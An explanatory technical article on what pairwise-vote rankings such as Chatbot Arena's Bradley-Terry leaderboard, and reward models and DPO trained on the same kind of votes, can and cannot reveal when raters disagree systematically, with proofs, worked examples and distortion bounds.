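# What rankings built from pairwise votes can identify when raters disagree systematically

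## Pairwise votes and the single-score model

In a pairwise comparison, a person says which of two options is better. Psychologists, sports statisticians and scholars of voting have worked with such judgements for about a century. AI developers now rely on them for public leaderboards, which rank language models by the votes of people who see two anonymous answers side by side. They also use them to build reward models, which score answers and then guide the training of another model. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website, open to anyone, that collects votes rather than marks because people can choose between two answers without a common marking scheme.

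A statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model, then turns the votes into one score per option. Ernst Zermelo introduced this model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. It has no term for the raters, the people who vote. Some of the variation in their votes is systematic disagreement, meaning stable differences between raters in which option they prefer. The rest is noise, the variation that would remain if the same rater judged the same pair again. Both affect the scores, and whether anyone can separate them afterwards depends mostly on what the collector of the votes recorded.

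### Scores, odds and Elo points

Give option A the score $u_A$ and option B the score $u_B$. In the Bradley-Terry model the probability that A wins a vote is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5 to 1. The formula means that the logarithm of A's odds against B equals A's score minus B's. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Clayton shows in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations from 19 Minutes* that this is an ordinary logistic regression, in which each vote is a row of data with a 1 for one contestant, a −1 for the other and zeros everywhere else.

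Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess in the 1960s, use the same curve with different units. If the players' ratings are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the expected result for A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}}$$

and after the game A's rating changes by $K(y - E_A)$, where $y$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. With $K = 20$, a win between equals is worth 10 points. A favourite who leads by 400 points gains only about 2 for winning and loses about 18 for an upset.

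The number 400 in the formula fixes the scale, so win rates convert directly into points:

| Win rate of A over B | Odds | Gap in natural log-odds | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 0.04 | 7 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 69% | 2.25 to 1 | 0.81 | 141 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 91% | 10 to 1 | 2.30 | 400 |

An Elo rating changes after every game, which suits chess players, whose strength changes over time. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. A language model's ability, by contrast with a chess player's, is more or less constant, as Clayton notes. Chiang and colleagues dropped Elo updates for that leaderboard because Bradley-Terry scores are better for statistical estimation, but people still speak of a model's "Elo".

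### What one score takes for granted

A single list of scores rests on several assumptions, and they can fail separately.

The single-score model places all options on one scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C, by a margin at least as wide as the larger of the other two. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard counterexample. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that no list of scores can reproduce such cyclic preferences.

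In the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds must also add up along a chain. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The odds multiply, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the model predicts that A beats C in 69% of votes, whether or not anyone has compared them. This rule lets a leaderboard of 427 models describe all 90,951 possible pairs with 426 free parameters, although each pair could in principle have its own win rate.

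The single-score model also assumes that all raters share the same scale, so the chance that one chatbot beats another depends only on their scores, not on who is voting. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, regard this assumption as the main conceptual flaw in ranking chatbots this way.

The software still returns scores when an assumption fails. Chiang and colleagues define their target as the scores that predict the votes with the smallest average error (strictly, the smallest cross-entropy loss), and these exist whether or not the Bradley-Terry formula is true. If every pair has equal weight, these scores rank the options in the same order as the Borda score, which is an option's average probability of winning against the others. Chiang and colleagues also use error bars that remain valid when the formula is wrong. These error bars measure how precisely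 the votes determine the best-fitting scores, so they can be very narrow even when the raters agree on nothing.

### Noise in the rater or differences between raters

These probabilities might arise because an option makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In modern notation, the impression of option $i$ is $X_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i$, a fixed utility plus a random error, and the rater picks the option that makes the stronger impression. Thurstone's model uses normally distributed errors. Drawing them instead from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The choice makes little difference in practice, and both models give 69% for the chain above.

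The same picture covers longer rankings. If a rater sorts several options by their impressions and the errors are Gumbel, the result is the Plackett-Luce model. It builds a ranking from the top down, and at each step the chance that option $i$ comes next is

$$\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the options still unplaced. Adding a new option therefore never changes the odds between two old ones. Economists have a stock objection to that property. Let commuters split evenly between the car and a red bus, then add a blue bus that is identical to the red one. The model predicts a third of the commuters for each, when the sensible guess is that the car keeps its half and the buses share the rest.

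These formulas do not specify how often the error $\varepsilon_i$ changes. In Thurstone's interpretation, a rater draws a new error at every judgement, so the error is noise. But suppose each rater draws one set of errors and keeps it permanently. Each rater then has a fixed ranking and always votes consistently with it, but different raters' rankings conflict. If each rater votes once, the pooled votes still follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so a good fit is not evidence that raters share a scale.

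### How Arena turns votes into a leaderboard

The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then shows the models' names and draws a new pair. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count only if the voter did not yet know the names, and people may vote as often as they like. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. On 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its Text leaderboard, based on 9,241,799 votes.

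Since March 2026 the site has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since 12 May the votes from these battles have also counted towards the leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same developer as the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrects for both by adding terms to the regression. The "style control" version of the leaderboard similarly adds terms for features such as an answer's length and formatting. Each term has one coefficient for all raters, so raters who like bullet points get the same average correction as raters who dislike them.

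Arena also discards some votes. When it tightened its filters in July 2025, it removed about 10% of votes by filtering out repeats of very common prompts, and up to 4% more by filtering out prompts that tried to make a model reveal its name. In September 2025 it began to drop users with statistically anomalous voting patterns because it considered their votes arbitrary. The changelog gives no formula for this filter. Chiang and colleagues had earlier proposed a test that compares each of a user's votes with past votes on the same pair and adds up the evidence that the user departs from the crowd. A test like this could remove users with a firm minority taste along with those who click at random, since both depart from the crowd.

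Some models appear in far more battles than others. Under the sampling policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models typically have equal chances of selection, but new and leading ones can get more, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the list. To compensate for uneven sampling, the regression weights each vote by the inverse of how often its pair comes up, as if every pair had met equally often. Arena says this keeps the scores unbiased under any sampling policy. That is true of how models are sampled, but the weights don't correct for the mix of raters, and a person who votes a hundred times still counts a hundred times.

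The Bradley-Terry formula gives ties no probability, so whoever fits the model must choose how to count them. The code that Clayton describes counts a tie, or any other vote without a winner, as half a win and half a loss. That would include votes for "both are bad". A pair of models that every rater calls a tie then gets the same score gap, zero, as a pair that splits the raters evenly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli et al., 2024) instead uses models that give a tie its own probability. In one of these, the Rao-Kupper model, A wins outright with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B - \eta)})$, where the threshold $\eta$ is larger when raters are readier to call a tie. Arena also publishes a second Text table that leaves out ties. The leading model has 4,273 votes in the main table and 3,309 in the second, so more than a fifth of its battles had no winner. Its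 score rises from 1526 to 1550 when ties are left out.

For display, Arena multiplies the fitted scores by 400 and adds 1000, a step it describes as cosmetic. The result matches the chess convention only if the scores are base-10 log-odds. Arena's post uses natural logarithms, which would make a 400-point gap equal to odds of 2.7 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. The base makes little difference at the top of the table, where Gemini 4 Carbon led the runner-up by 7 points on 22 November. That lead corresponds to a win rate of 51.0% with base-10 logarithms and 50.4% with natural logarithms.

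Each score has a confidence interval and, since November 2025, a "rank spread", the best and worst rank that the intervals allow. In one recent snapshot, the top three models scored 1526±10, 1522±5 and 1511±6. The first could be as low as 1516 and the third as high as 1517, so the leader's spread runs from 1 to 3. The confidence interval covers sampling error, which shrinks as votes accumulate. Ten million more votes would narrow it but wouldn't show whether the raters who preferred the runner-up were wavering or had a stable preference.

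### The same likelihood in reward models

A reward model applies the formula to answers. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

where $r$ is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Training adjusts the network until the votes in the data set are as probable as possible, which is the same maximum-likelihood fit as before. The difference lies in what gets a score. A leaderboard has a few hundred models and a separate number for each. A reward model has a single function for all possible answers, and as Fang and colleagues explain, sharing the function is what allows predictions about answers on which nobody has voted.

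The function $r$ takes a prompt and an answer, but not the rater. If half the raters want short replies and half want long ones, $r$ must still give each reply one number, and the model trained against it will be optimized to raise that number. The two uses have also begun to merge. In July 2026 Arena launched AutoEvals, which rank new models with reward models built from the site's votes; the one for images was trained on more than 3 million pairs.

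### The 60% puzzle

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable from a given type of data if unlimited data of that type would determine it uniquely. The definition sets aside the ordinary trouble of small samples. If two different states of the world produce exactly the same distribution of data, a larger sample cannot tell them apart. (A quantity is generically identifiable if the exceptions make up a set of measure zero, so that hitting one would take a perfect coincidence.)

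Votes identify only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores, because adding 50 to every score leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged. Analysts therefore fix one score by hand. LMArena (2025) pinned an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points to make scores comparable over time. Fixing a score this way loses nothing of interest, since nobody needs the absolute level.

The loss is more serious when raters may disagree. Suppose A beats B in 60% of a very large number of votes, each from a different person. Every rater could have a 60% chance of choosing A, or 60% of raters could always choose A while the other 40% always choose B. In both cases, the votes are independent and each has a 60% chance of going to A, so the fitted gap is the same, 0.41 in log-odds or 70 Elo points, with the same error bar.

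The difference between the two populations matters to anyone who has to act on the score. If everyone is given A, 60% of judgements will favour that decision in either population. Giving each rater a personal default would satisfy everyone in the second population but achieve nothing in the first, where every rater is already more likely to prefer A.

On a leaderboard where people write their own prompts, votes can also split because the tasks differ, even if all raters agree about every prompt. For example, A might be better on 60% of the prompts and B on 40%. Haghtalab and colleagues include this case in the previous one by treating a person's task as part of that person's type. That works for their purposes, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to build different models for different people or one model that adapts to the task.

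The problem remains when there are more options. Haghtalab and colleagues construct two populations of users who rank six models, *a* to *f*. In the first, 60% of users rank them *a, b, c, d, e, f* and 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. In the second, ten rankings are equally common, and *f* is fourth in all of them. For every pair in both populations, 60% of users prefer the model earlier in the alphabet, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the models alphabetically. The top three then include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first, 40% of users find their favourite in last place.

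The example also breaks the chain rule. Since *a* beats *b* in 60% of votes and *b* beats *c* in 60%, *a* should beat *c* in 69%, but it wins only 60%. An analyst who checked the fit would notice this misfit, but it is identical in the two populations, so the analyst could not tell from it which population had voted.

### Four types of data

Whether the puzzle has a solution depends on what the data contain beyond the result of each vote. Four types of data are common: single votes with no information about the rater, several votes by one known rater, votes labeled with the rater's group, and choices from menus of three or more options.

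Single unlabelled votes, as in the case just described, identify only the 60% when there are two options. Public leaderboard data are close to this. The 140,000 conversations that LMArena released in 2025 have a code for each session, but the main fields include no code for the person. About 70% of the votes were the first in their session. Later votes in a session probably come from the same user as the first, but each compares a new pair of models, and the conversation already includes the winning answer from the previous round.

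A second vote on the same pair by the same rater helps show whether a 60–40 split comes from raters who all lean 60–40 or from raters who each have a fixed favourite. Each rater's two votes agree 52% of the time in the first case (0.6² + 0.4²) and always in the second. Other populations fall between these rates, so the agreement rate measures how widely the raters' leanings are spread. This calculation assumes that the two votes are independent given the rater's taste, so people who remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent will look more opinionated than they are. Mixture models go further and sort raters into hidden groups, each with its own scores, but they generally need more votes per rater.

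Group labels such as country, age or profession help to the extent that they match the split among raters. If all the A voters live in one country and all the B voters in another, A's win rates of 100% and 0% show the split even with one vote per person. If A's win rate is 60% in both countries, the same ambiguity remains within each country. Equal results across groups show that the label used does not divide the raters, but another label might.

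Asking users to choose from more than two models can distinguish populations with identical pairwise win rates, even when every vote is anonymous and nobody votes twice. A single question with the options *a*, *b* and *f* is enough for the two six-model populations. In the polarised one, 60% of users pick *a* and 40% pick *f*. In the one with ten rankings, 60% pick *a*, 40% pick *b*, and nobody picks *f*.

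## Proofs of what one pooled score reports when raters disagree

A Bradley-Terry fit returns one score per option even when no list of scores can reproduce the win rates. Several proofs establish how the fit orders the options and how far that order can differ from what raters value on average.

### The fitted order is the Borda order

Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of votes between options $a$ and $c$ that go to $a$, and suppose that every pair comes up equally often. At the best-fitting scores $\hat u$, a small change in any one score no longer makes the votes more probable, so the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For option $a$ this condition works out as

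$$\sum_{c \ne a} \sigma(\hat u_a - \hat u_c) = \sum_{c \ne a} p(a,c)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the Bradley-Terry curve. The left side is the total of the win rates that the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is the total that $a$ really achieves. The fit can therefore be wrong about every single pair, but it always gets each option's total right.

Adding $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$ to both sides, as if each option were also compared with itself, makes the left side $S(\hat u_a)$. Here $S(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - \hat u_c)$ runs over all the options, so it is the same function for each of them. Since $S$ rises with $t$, an option with a larger total has a higher score. Dividing the total by the number of rivals gives the Borda score, so both scores rank the options in the same order.

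*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for reward models and credits *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (Rajkumar and Agarwal, 2014) with similar earlier results. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but isn't an input to the model, such as a rater's identity or a random slip in one judgement. The derivation uses only the win rates, so it covers both.

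### A majority winner in second place

Suppose 51% of raters rank three options A, B, C and the other 49% rank them B, C, A, and everyone votes accordingly. A beats each rival with 51% of the votes, which makes it the majority winner. B beats C every time. The Borda scores are

- A: (0.51 + 0.51) / 2 = 0.51
- B: (0.49 + 1) / 2 = 0.745
- C: (0.49 + 0) / 2 = 0.245

so B comes first. Solving the conditions above gives B a score of 0.71, A a score of 0 and C a score of −0.80, which puts B about 123 Elo points ahead of an option that beats it.

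| Pair | Actual win rate | Win rate implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are off by 18 points, but each option's predicted win rates still add up to the correct total. For example, A's two win rates add up to 102% in both columns.

Putting B first may be reasonable, since nobody ranks B last, while 49% of raters rank A last. But B leads only because C is on the list, and no rater prefers C to B. Without C, A is first with 51%. The same thing can happen on a leaderboard that lists a model and a weaker version of it, when raters agree about those two but disagree about a competitor.

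Raters can also gain from voting tactically under the Borda order, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If A's supporters voted for C over B, against their real opinion, A would win with a Borda score of 0.51, ahead of C at 0.50 and B at 0.49.

An analyst who has only the win rates can use rules other than Borda. The Copeland rule, for example, counts how many rivals each option beats by a majority, and it puts A first. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, among rules that award points for each place in a rater's ranking, Borda is the only one, up to rescaling, that an analyst can compute from win rates alone.

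### Which pairs the raters see

So far every pair has come up equally often. When some pairs come up more than others, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, apart from a constant, the fit minimises a weighted average of the mismatch between true and fitted win rates (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). Each pair is weighted by how often it comes up. If the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right, the weights stop mattering once there are enough votes, because the fit can match every pair. If the formula is wrong, the fit has to balance errors on some pairs against errors on others, and that balance depends on the weights.

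In the 51–49 example, let the pair B–C come up $w$ times as often as each of the other two pairs. When $w$ is close to zero, almost all the votes involve A, which wins 51% of them, so A comes first. The order flips at the value of $w$ that gives A and B equal scores. With equal scores, A's condition requires a fitted win rate of 52% over C, and B's condition becomes $0.01 = 0.48w$, so $w$ is 1/48. The lead therefore passes from A to B when B–C's share of all votes rises above about 1%, even though the raters' opinions stay the same.

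Arena compensates for uneven sampling with inverse-probability weighting, which removes this dependence. If raters see B–C once for every thousand times they see A–B, each B–C vote counts a thousand times as much, and B returns to first place. But a handful of votes can then strongly influence the result.

Weighting cannot help with a pair that has no votes, such as two models that were never on the site at the same time. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that the Borda ranking becomes ambiguous when some pairs never meet, and may differ from the Bradley-Terry ranking even if the Bradley-Terry model is true. For example, an option that has met only strong opponents has a low average win rate. The Bradley-Terry fit compensates by using the chain rule to predict how the option would do against the rest, but systematic disagreement can break that rule.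 Equal weights are also only a convention for how much each pair counts, and the order still depends on which options are on the list.

The formula can even fit perfectly because of how a data set pairs its options. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the winning and losing answers to a prompt are statistically independent, one list of scores reproduces all the win rates. Developers can arrange this by pairing an answer from a good generator with a separately drawn answer from a bad one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often the good generator produces it to how often the bad one does. A good fit to such data results from the pairing, so it can't show whether raters would agree.

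### When the order matches average utility

Many people would want a pooled score to reflect average utility, the mean over raters of how much each values an option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches the order of average utility when raters' deviations from each option's average are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option (a mild technical condition also applies). Of two options, the one with the higher average then beats any third option at least as often as the other does, and it wins more than half of their direct comparisons, so its Borda score is higher.

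Random error in a judgement might well meet this condition, but systematic disagreement often won't. A rater who likes long answers tends to like all the models that write them, so the deviations are not independent. Deviations are also more widely spread for more divisive options. In these cases the order may still be right, but the theorem shows that nothing guarantees it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers, most of whom are from high-income families, which answers they find helpful. Some answers include information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes and find this information a nuisance that lowers their utility by 1 unit, while the other 20% gain 20 units from it. Including it raises average utility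 by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, but 80% of the votes go against it. A model trained on those votes will include less about the grant in its answers.

Here the majority outvotes a minority with more at stake. Another example from the same paper shows that Borda scores can misrank options by average value even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair. Option *a* is worth 10 to 60% of raters and 0 to the rest, *b* is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and *c* is worth 2 to everyone, so the averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. Option *a* wins 60% of votes against each rival, and *b* wins 90% against *c*. But *b* finishes first, with a Borda score of 0.65 to *a*'s 0.60.

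Both examples arise because, when raters vote without error, an option's Borda score depends only on its position in each rater's ranking. The grant information counts as a low-income student's favourite whether it is worth 20 units to them or 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to extreme preferences can also be dangerous, since it would let a few people with very strong feelings decide for everyone.

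No method that uses only the votes can always identify which option has the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two options and two possible populations. Option *a* is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, *b* is worth 3 to half of the raters and −1 to the other half, an average of 1. In the second, *b* is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, an average of −1. Votes split 50–50 in both populations, so any such method must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

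Those raters always vote the same way on a given pair. Votes from noisy raters carry a little more information, because a rater who cares a lot about the difference votes more consistently than one who barely notices it. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, explain why single votes still don't identify the ranking by average utility. Let $L$ be a rater's utility for one option minus the utility for another, and let the rater choose the first with probability $\sigma(\beta L)$, where $\beta$ sets how decisive raters are. Pooled votes reveal the average of $\sigma(\beta L)$, but the ranking by average utility depends on the average of $L$. Because $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, the average of $\sigma(\beta L)$ can be below one half while the average of $L$ is above zero.

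### How much average utility a pooled ranking can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss in average utility with a ratio called distortion. They assume that every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that votes are noisy in the way just described, with the same $\beta$ for everyone. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers with unlimited votes, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means that the method achieves the best average utility in every population, and a distortion of 2.5 means that in some population it delivers only 40% of the best.

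If each rater casts one vote, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. At $\beta = 5$, where a rater chooses an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99.3% of votes, the formula gives about 2.5.

The proof constructs an example in which one option has a higher average utility than all the others but can't be identified from the votes. Let $\beta = 5$, and suppose about 20% of raters value this special option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their votes only about four times as far from an even split (49 points, to 99%, compared with 12 points, to 62%). The majority is about four times as large, so the two effects cancel and the special option wins exactly half of its votes.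 All the other pairs also split evenly, so the data don't distinguish the special option, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of every other option is 0.08. The ratio of these averages rises to the bound as the majority's 0.1 and the minority's share of raters shrink towards zero.

Several votes per rater could in principle reveal the minority, because the same people would keep choosing the special option. Gölz and colleagues show that many standard rules still do no better than the bound. The bound applies to every rule, including Borda, that gives an option no more than an equal share of the probability when that option loses a majority vote against each of the others.

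Borda's guarantee is weaker. Its distortion is always above the bound but never exceeds the bound's square, which is 6.4 at $\beta = 5$. When raters are decisive, its distortion is at least close to $\beta$.

A different rule, maximal lotteries, meets the bound exactly. It returns a probability for each option instead of a ranking. The margin of $x$ over $y$ is $x$'s share of the votes between them minus $y$'s share. In a game where two players each pick an option and score the margin of their own pick over the other's, a maximal lottery is the best random strategy, so no option beats it on average. If there is a majority winner, such as A in the 51–49 example, the lottery always picks it. If three options beat one another in a circle by equal margins, each gets a probability of one third.

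The proof of the guarantee is short. Let $x^*$ be the option with the highest average utility and $U$ stand for average utility. Since no option beats the lottery on average, it wins at least half of its votes against $x^*$. The Bradley-Terry curve has a slope of 1/4 in the middle, and its average slope from the middle to the end of the range is $\ell = (\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$, which is smaller. This caps the win rate in terms of the two utilities:

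$$0 \le P(\text{lottery beats } x^*) - \tfrac12 \le \beta\left[\tfrac14\, U(\text{lottery}) - \ell\, U(x^*)\right]$$

Rearranging gives $U(x^*)/U(\text{lottery}) \le 1/(4\ell)$, which is the bound above. The proof for Borda uses this step twice, once to compare the winner with the field and once to compare the field with $x^*$, which produces the square.

All of these bounds grow with $\beta$, so they give no guarantee when raters' votes contain no noise. Earlier research on voting assumed noiseless votes, and under that assumption Borda's distortion is infinite. In the proofs of these bounds, noise in the votes is the only evidence of how strongly raters feel.

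### Training that must stay close to a reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot to give answers that a reward model scores highly, but limits how far those answers may drift from those of a reference model, usually the same model before this training. The limit, again in terms of Kullback-Leibler divergence, heavily penalizes the chatbot for often giving answers that the reference model would almost never give. The choice is therefore often among answers far from the top of the ranking, so the order of those answers matters too.

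Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. A numerical version of their construction shows how, using $\beta = 5$ and three answers to one prompt. For 97% of raters, *c* is worth 1, *a* is worth 0.2 and *b* is worth 0. For the other 3%, *b* is worth 1, and *a* and *c* are worth 0. The averages are 0.97 for *c*, 0.19 for *a* and 0.03 for *b*.

In the vote data, *c* appears about 150 times as often as *a* or *b*, so nearly every vote on *a* or *b* compares it with *c*. Both usually lose, but *b* wins 3.6% of these votes, mostly from its few enthusiasts, while *a* wins 3.2%. Raters prefer *a* to *b* by 71% to 29% in direct comparisons, but this pair is too rare to change the scores much, so *b* scores higher than *a*.

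Without a limit on drift this would be harmless, because *c* has the highest score and training would choose it. But if the reference model gives *a* and *b* about equally often and almost never gives *c*, training within the limit can shift between *a* and *b* but can't make *c* common. It then picks *b*, and average utility is 0.03 when it could have been 0.19, which is more than 6 times higher. With $\beta = 10$, a minority of 0.02%, and *c* correspondingly more common in the votes, the same construction gives a ratio of 500.

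Nash learning from human feedback applies maximal lotteries to training. It looks for a model whose answers win at least half of the votes, on average, against any other model within the same limit. Its guarantee stays at the bound from the previous section. For each approach, the table gives the distortion at $\beta = 5$ or how the distortion grows.

| Situation | Bradley-Terry scores | Maximal lotteries or Nash learning |
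|---|---|---|
| Free choice among the options | above 2.5, at most 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Trained model must stay close to a reference model | can grow exponentially with β | 2.5 |
| Same, and the two options in a pair are not drawn independently | no upper limit | 2.5 |

Gölz and colleagues see the last row as a warning for Chatbot Arena, because it doesn't sample all models equally often. The warning applies most directly to unweighted scores. Inverse-probability weighting removes this particular problem when each pair has enough votes.

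A result can also be good on average but bad for one group. In the 51–49 example, the maximal lottery always picks A, the last choice of 49% of raters. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the population as a whole but not its subgroups. The paper looks for a guarantee that holds for several groups at once, which may overlap but must be specified in advance. Training separately for every combination of $K$ groups could require solving up to $2^K$ training problems, each with only a fraction of the votes.

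### What direct alignment can learn

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the votes. DPO scores each answer by how much its probability has changed relative to the reference model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that, with enough votes, DPO still orders the answers to a prompt by their Borda scores, computed against the alternatives in the training data.

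Shirali and colleagues defend average utility as the right target. A person's votes fix that person's utilities only up to an added constant. Adding a constant to one group's utilities can change which group is worst off, so a rule that helps the worst-off group could give different results for the same votes. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' utilities avoid this problem, and the plain average is the one that treats everyone equally. They accept that a policymaker might still have reasons to favour disadvantaged people.

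DPO can miss this target by favouring mediocre answers. In one example, a third of raters strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the last third slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but medium summaries win 50.3% of votes against either, so DPO prefers them. In another example, with two types of raters and three answers, raising the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

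Shirali and colleagues also extend the impossibility result to noisy voters. For any smooth relation between utility and votes, anonymous votes are not enough to guarantee recovering the ranking by average utility. Methods that minimise an average loss over anonymous votes, which include most practical methods, cannot make even a partial correction because they cannot estimate how much raters' utilities differ.

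Two votes from the same person are enough for the partial correction. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict the chance that one rater makes two given choices. Applying it to the same choice twice gives the chance that a rater picks an option both times. Subtracting the square of the option's overall win rate gives the variance of the win probability across raters. In the 60% puzzle, this is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 if every rater leans 60–40, and 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24 if every rater has a fixed favourite. Raters don't have to see the same pair twice, but if they don't, the correction relies on the model to generalise from other pairs. The correction is also approximate, and it is poor when raters have very strong preferences. In a simulation with three types of raters, ordinary DPO favoured answers in the middle, while the corrected version moved to the two regions where average utility was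 highest.

Full recovery is possible if one member of every type votes on every pair. Let $\Delta_u$ be how much more type $u$ values the second answer than the first. If each type votes by the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds that a unanimous panel picks the second answer are

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose the second})}{P(\text{all choose the first})} = \prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

so unanimous votes alone reveal the total, and hence the average, difference in utility. Training on them is wasteful, because it discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct method of this kind that reliably finds the right answer must do the same. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, which uses all the votes but costs more.

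The experimenters tested the unanimous-vote method on Llama-3-8B, a small language model, with three types of simulated raters whose preferences depended only on length. Reward models trained on anonymous votes agreed with average utility in 89.6% of test cases, and those trained on unanimous votes in 93.9%. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The gain was modest, and it came from raters whose types the experimenters had defined.

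### Worst cases and typical cases

A distortion bound describes the worst case among populations that fit the assumptions. The exponential example combines a tiny minority of just the right size with vote data dominated by an answer that the reference model hardly ever gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the vote data and the reference model. For a version of RLHF that caps the rewards, the distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to $\beta B$, where $B$ is the largest log-ratio between how often an answer appears in the vote data and how often the reference model gives it. When the two frequencies match, the distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, the best possible rate. Developers who collect votes on the reference model's own answers would be close to this case,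 while those who reuse votes on other models' answers might not be.

Shirali and colleagues examined how often the order is fragile, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much groups of respondents valued each answer and calculated the Borda order from those estimates. The order was stable in about 80% of the questions. In the other 306, changing how often each option appears as an opponent could change the order, and in 136 of those it could change the top option. For example, one question asked whether respondents would consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase and offered four answers. Borda put a lukewarm answer first, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group, while average utility favoured "not at all likely". The respondents had not compared options in pairs, so these orders rest on a model of how they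 would have voted.

The size of the loss, measured as a ratio, depends on what counts as zero utility. If every option in the hidden-option example were worth an extra 0.5 to everyone, all the votes would stay the same, but the averages would be 0.70 and 0.58 and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.2. The ratio also assumes that one person's utility can be compared with another's, which no number of votes can confirm.

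Ranking models by average utility in a real population takes repeated votes. Aiyer and Shao consider raters who judge the same pair on the same task $d$ times, with independent errors. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap in average utility between two models. A simple method estimates each rater's utilities and averages them, but it is biased because it cuts off estimates beyond the permitted range, and it therefore needs at least on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats. Better methods need only on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$, and no method can improve on that order. One of them replaces the usual estimate of a rater's log-odds after $W$ wins, $\log(W/(d-W))$, with $H_W - H_{d-W}$, where $H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$. Four wins out of four then give 2.08 instead of infinity, and the remaining bias shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows.

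The logarithm hides a factor that depends on $\beta$. For a rater whose true log-odds are 5, this estimate averages about 4.6 even after 100 repeats. Another of their methods varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number of repeats on average. Arena's early data has too few votes per user even for that method.

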